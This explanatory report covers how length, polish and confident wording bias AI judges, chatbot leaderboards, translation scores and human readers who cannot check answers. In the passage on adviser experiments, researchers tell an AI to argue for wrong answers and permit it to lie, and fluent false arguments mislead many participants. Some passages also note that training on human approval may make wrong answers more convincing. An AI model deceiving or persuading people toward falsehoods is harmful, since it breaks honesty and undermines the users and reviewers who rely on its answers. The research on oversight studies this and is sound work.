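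Padding raised scores very little. With Llama 3.1 8B, the judge with the most detailed published results, a slightly longer version scored about 0.16 points higher on average. An edit to length that was meant to lower the score lowered it by 0.60 points. A claim that the author had carefully revised the answer raised the score of an unchanged answer by 0.78 points. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points, but a note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by nearly half a point.

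All seven judges lowered scores for unfavourable cues more than they raised them for favourable ones. The average gain ranged from 0.02 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the average loss ranged from 0.36 to 0.94. AI judges therefore share the human weakness for surface cues. For developers who rely on them, surface flaws seem to be a greater danger than favourable cues, because they can make a good answer look worse than it is.

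Xu and colleagues lengthened the answers without adding content, so their experiment is closer than Arena's votes to the trial LMSYS wanted. The small gain from padding is weak evidence that part of the length effect on Arena comes from what the longer answers contain. The edits were slight, and the seven judges were AI models that scored one answer at a time, while Arena's voters are people who see two answers side by side. None of the judges is among the strongest models of late 2026.

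Xu and colleagues also examined the internal vectors of three judges and, like the researchers who removed the AI-like style from chatbots' prose, found directions that corresponded to particular biases. Adding such a direction to the vectors lowered the scores of unaltered answers, and subtracting it brought the scores of altered answers back to near normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Given one unfairly lowered score and one fair one, a simple predictor based on these directions identified the unfair one 82% of the time, on kinds of question absent from its training data. A language model given only the text did so 63% of the time. The predictor could help people decide which AI verdicts to check by hand, but it requires access to the judge's internals.

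### Translations that lost marks for extra text

Extra text had the opposite effect at WMT 2024, an annual machine-translation competition. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the translations that eight general-purpose models produced for it. Most of the models sometimes added notes, offered several versions or refused to translate. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this most, while GPT-4 and Aya 23 almost never did.

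Notes and alternatives were most common when the text was short and lacked context. For example, the single word "Right" could translate into German as *richtig* ("correct") or *rechts* ("to the right"), with no context to show which is meant. A human translator might well offer both and explain the difference. A scoring system designed for one translation can't reward this and may count the second version as an error.

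Briakou and colleagues removed every passage on which any of the models had added text or refused to translate, which was less than 13% of the total. On an automatic measure of translation quality, Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group for two of the eight languages before the removal and for six afterward.

Professional-style human scoring gave a similar result. Reviewers marked errors, and each one added to a penalty score, so lower scores in the next table are better.

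| Model | German, all passages | German, after removal | Spanish, all passages | Spanish, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.28 | 1.56 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 1.93 | 1.82 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

GPT-4's scores hardly changed when the passages were removed, so those passages were probably no harder to translate than the rest. Gemini and Claude seem to have lost marks on them because of how they responded. Reviewers often recorded the extra text as an addition, an omission or a failure to translate, and their penalties varied inconsistently from 5 to 25 points. The scores are better evidence than the groupings here, because having fewer passages made the test less able to separate the models. Gemini and Claude both moved into the top group for German, but so did Command R+, whose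 score had not improved.

The adjusted scores are still too high for some models because the removed passages include refusals, which were the most common problem overall and the main one for Claude. A refusal is useless to someone who needs a translation, even if the model could have translated the text well. The four researchers also work at Google, which makes Gemini, the model that gained most from the change. But the scores themselves came from a public competition, and the steady results for GPT-4 support the researchers' interpretation.

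The researchers mention in a footnote that telling a model to output only the translation "works quite well". A short instruction would therefore remove most of the penalty for adding notes and alternatives, and the original scores underestimated what Gemini could do. The researchers don't expect such instructions to fix every refusal.

### Why extra text helps in one test and hurts in the other

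Arena's voters have no reference answer to compare against. An extra explanation might be useful to them, and if it isn't, they can skip it. The people and programs that score translations compare the output with the source text, and every sentence in one is supposed to correspond to a sentence in the other. The same two-version answer about "Right" could therefore win votes on Arena and lose marks at WMT, even though the model's knowledge of German is the same.

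People who rely on raw Arena votes will tend to overestimate a wordy model, while those who rely on raw translation scores will tend to underestimate it. Versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro appear in both tests. An April 2024 preview fell from 11th to 18th on Arena when LMSYS controlled for style, while the version at WMT gained when Briakou and colleagues excluded the passages with extra text.

Trained writers rejected the prompted chatbots' fiction for its clichés, but general readers slightly preferred it, so the adjustment a ranking needs might depend on who the readers are as well as on the kind of test.

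### Whether style should count

Some people object that style control discounts part of what makes an answer good. A clear layout helps a reader find the relevant step in a set of instructions, and a friendly tone may be what someone wants from a chatbot. LMArena itself describes tone and formatting, along with helpfulness, as components of human preference. On this view, a model whose explanations are clear should rank above one whose explanations are equally knowledgeable but unclear.

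The objection is right about usefulness. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions should care how its answers read, and the unadjusted ranking better shows which answers people like. Style control can also remove substance by mistake, as with step-by-step reasoning. Unlike length, an answer's position on the screen benefits nobody, so Arena can correct the bias towards the answer on the left without controversy.

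It is much less convincing as a defence of using votes to measure capability. Users can often change a model's style with one instruction, as with the translations, but an instruction can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A company choosing a model to analyse contracts would do better to compare the models at equal length and formatting, and then request the layout it wants. The unadjusted ranking also gives developers a reason to spend effort on charm, which Zuckerberg said was relatively easy to add.

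Publishing both rankings, as Arena does, is therefore better than choosing one, and a large gap between a model's two ranks is itself useful information. Neither ranking solves the problem Wu and Aji found, because style control adjusts for how an answer looks, not for whether the voter noticed it was wrong.

Arena has also begun to measure what people do with a model's work. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, partly by whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. It also counts corrections, and since September it has given models credit for work that needed no correction. Someone who has to use a file has more reason to notice its faults than someone who picks the better-looking of two answers. But users can still download a bad file because it looks polished, and they may find its faults only after the session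 has ended.

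## Long and confident answers when the reader cannot check them

Most people who ask a chatbot a question see only one answer, unlike voters on Arena, who see two side by side. They often ask because they don't know the answer, so they can judge the reply by little except how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that readers in this position trusted models too much and could hardly tell the models' right answers from wrong ones.

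### Two ways to misjudge an answer

The experiments had 301 participants in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

The researchers also recorded each model's confidence, which participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

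They then compared the confidence of people and models in two ways. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, the researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between the group's average confidence and its accuracy)

Suppose a reader gives half the answers a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 70% chance, but only 60% of each half are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 20 points.

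These readers also struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC measures this ability as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the reader was more confident in the right answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the readers.

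The models' confidence was also much better calibrated than the readers'. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' errors came mainly from overconfidence. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who expected a model's usual accuracy would look overconfident on such a hard set. But the difficulty of the questions wouldn't explain why readers were so poor at picking out the wrong answers. People who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at picking them out.

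### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Each response began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, regardless of its actual confidence, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the evidence favoured no real difference. This is close to the trial that LMSYS wanted for chatbot rankings, because the researchers controlled the length. However, the long explanations contained reasons as well as padding, so readers may have been more confident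 because they saw an argument, even though they couldn't assess it.

The opening words also had a strong effect, which suggested that a model should say it is unsure when its confidence is low. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved compared with the ordinary explanations. But no reader used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence, and with such a chatbot people might learn to rely on the wording or stop noticing it.

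Matched wording helped participants judge the model but did not make their own answers more accurate. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

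These models are old. Current ones would get far more of the questions right, which would reduce overconfidence, but their remaining errors might be no easier to spot. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

### Advisers with good and bad records

Someone who can't judge a single answer might still learn from experience which adviser to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). The researchers chose hard questions, and participants got only about half right.

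Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The next table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation.

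| Last question | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

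When the screen showed the correct answer after each conversation, people relied less on an adviser that had kept misleading them, although 61% still followed it on a question they were unsure about. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, as each of those groups had only about 50 people.

The 67% who followed the good adviser in that experiment were all misled into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Participants began the last conversation with the right answer, and were on average 95% confident in it, but the adviser argued for the wrong one. Feedback cut the share misled by the bad adviser from 48% to 21% but raised the share misled by the good one from 38% to 67%. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is usually sensible. But when someone's job is to catch a good system's rare errors,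 a long run of correct answers can lead them to stop checking.

Much of the persuasion came from the adviser's arguments. In the same experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint that named the supposedly correct answer, and 17% of them changed their answer on the last question. Among those who had a conversation, 42% did. The advice was false in both cases, so fluent arguments for a wrong answer more than doubled the share of people who switched to it.

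### Rejecting a claim but still trusting the adviser

Even without feedback, participants could partly tell good advice from bad. In the first four conversations of the experiment with confident participants, an adviser that disagreed with them changed their minds 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line hints were no more persuasive when they were right, so people must have been responding to something in the discussion.

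Yet participants who had resisted false claims were no more wary of the adviser in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the experiment with unsure participants and no feedback, people did think the adviser that had always been right made errors less often than the one that had always been wrong (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they did not rely on it more.

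The design also made a bad adviser unusually hard to recognise. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions that the participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two that they had answered confidently but wrongly. The always-right adviser and the always-wrong adviser therefore each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. In ordinary life, people who feel sure are probably right more than half the time, so repeated disagreement would be a better warning. In this study, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so they had some reason not to distrust an adviser for disagreeing.

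People's confidence in their original answer also affected how well they resisted falsehoods. In an analysis of all four experiments, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if participants were 50% confident. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

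All the evidence about missing feedback comes from psychology undergraduates at one American university. They earned nothing for correct answers and had all five conversations in a single session. A fourth experiment recruited a broader group of adults online, but everyone in it got feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%. The AI's messages were about four times as long, but the experiment can't show whether their length made them more persuasive.

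The researchers asked the AI to argue for false answers, but most wrong answers from chatbots are accidental. An accidental error may come with a weaker argument, or the model may state it just as confidently.

### What skilled users and novices see

Ordinary chatbot users sometimes provide their own feedback by questioning or testing an answer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, examined how this affects the failures users see. They sampled about 27,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025, and used AI models to rate the user's skill in each conversation and label any failures. A failure was visible if the conversation showed that something had gone wrong, for example because the user objected, and invisible if the conversation seemed to end well but the answer was inadequate. The researchers call one common type the "confidence trap",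 in which the AI states something false with unjustified certainty and the user accepts it.

The researchers left out two large batches of unusual conversations for their main results. Converting their percentages to a common base gives these approximate figures:

| Per 100 conversations | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64 | 24 |
| Visible failures only | 38 | 3 |
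| Both kinds | 12 | Fewer than 1 |
| Invisible failures only | 14 | 21 |

A skilled user who counted only visible failures would conclude that the AI fails in about half of conversations. A novice doing the same would conclude that it fails in about 3 or 4 out of 100, when the real figure is 24. Both would underestimate how often it fails on their own requests, but the novice's estimate would be much less accurate.

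Anyone who compared the two experiences might also misjudge the model. Skilled users made harder requests, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. After Potts and Sudhof adjusted for complexity and conversation length, greater skill was associated with more success. A skilled user can therefore see many failures because they are getting a lot out of the model, and may underestimate it if they forget how hard their requests are. A novice may think the same model is almost flawless because it has handled easy requests and nobody has pointed out its errors.

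The link between skill and visible failures is partly a result of how the conversations were labelled. The AI raters counted questioning and correcting the chatbot as signs of skill, and the same behaviour makes a failure visible. They also rated conversations rather than people, so the same person could count as skilled in one conversation and unskilled in another. Someone who spotted an error and left without mentioning it would look like someone who had missed it. The contrast still helps describe what different ways of using a chatbot reveal, but it is weaker evidence that training novices would make them notice more.

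### Why people check, and what they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, a sample that matched the population on age, income and other characteristics. Of those surveyed, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. People who were very familiar with AI had 2.64 times the odds of saying that it errs often, compared with people who were unfamiliar with it. But they were also more likely to trust its results, so knowing about errors did not generally turn people against AI.

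The survey also asked people to explain in their own words whether, why and how they check AI output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources. Those who don't check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it. Some had checked at first and stopped once the results seemed reliable, much as people in the adviser experiments became less wary of an adviser with a good record.

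People may exaggerate how often they check, and "sometimes" can mean rarely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. Both figures can be right, since a person may check one answer and use the next without checking it.

In the survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may skip checking when the only errors are hard to detect. They could therefore miss the parenting chatbot's more reasonable-looking errors.

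Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found some signs that finished-looking work gets less scrutiny. It examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced work such as documents, apps or code, users gave more detailed instructions but questioned the result less. The share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations, and the share who pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower. These differences are small, and polish may not be the cause. Anthropic notes that users may have tested the work elsewhere, or may have asked for things where factual accuracy mattered less.

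### How polish misdirects a reviewer

A reviewer who treats polish as a sign of correctness will check the wrong outputs. Suppose a company has 100 AI-written reports, 20 of which contain a serious error, and a reviewer has time to check 20 properly. A reviewer who picks reports at random will find four errors on average. But suppose most of the errors are in well-written reports, and only one is in the 20 clumsiest. A reviewer who checks those 20 will approve the other 19 faulty reports.

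The reviewer will also overestimate the system's accuracy. Clumsy writing led the reviewer to check 20 reports that were mostly good, and because 19 of them were sound, the system will seem 95% accurate. Only 61 of the 80 unchecked reports, or 76%, are sound.

Clumsiness can be a useful warning if a system's careless-looking outputs are wrong more often than its polished ones. But a reviewer can't find that out without checking some polished outputs too.

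### Feedback, stated uncertainty and independent checks

Of the remedies researchers have tested, feedback had the clearest effect on whom people trusted. It worked after only four conversations, but it was immediate and always correct, which is rare outside a laboratory. Someone who takes career advice from a chatbot may not learn for years whether it was good. Feedback also teaches people about the adviser in general, not about the specific answer they are reading, so it left them more exposed to a mistake by a good adviser. It can even put people off a system that is still the best available, as in the research on algorithm aversion.

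Stated uncertainty can help readers judge a particular answer if it tracks the model's errors to some degree, but the effect depends heavily on how a system presents it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that numerical confidence helped people in some earlier studies but can be hard to interpret or act on. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding errors. Coarser displays lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. One of these displays, which marked uncertainty on relations instead of single words, also led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

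Asking the AI to explain itself may make matters worse. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often people were wrong to accept an answer:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Half of the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have a false trust rate of 50%. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it had written afterwards. False trust was lowest when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. With both sides in front of them, readers can at least see where the answer might be wrong, instead of seeing only reasons to agree.

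A person can check an AI's answer without relying on the AI's description of its own reliability, by looking up a source, running the code or asking someone who knows the subject. The experiments above provide little evidence of how well this works. Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted to consulting outside sources, and Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers. Their results apply to people who have only the AI's words to go on, and a few minutes with a search engine could have changed many of the participants' answers.

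Checking everything would remove much of the benefit of using AI, so reviewers have to choose what to check. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model's own confidence would have been a much better guide than readers' impressions, but it was still higher for a wrong answer than for a right one in about a quarter of comparisons. A reviewer could check the answers with the lowest confidence and the highest stakes, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample would catch some confident errors and give the reviewer regular feedback on the system's accuracy, which most users never get.
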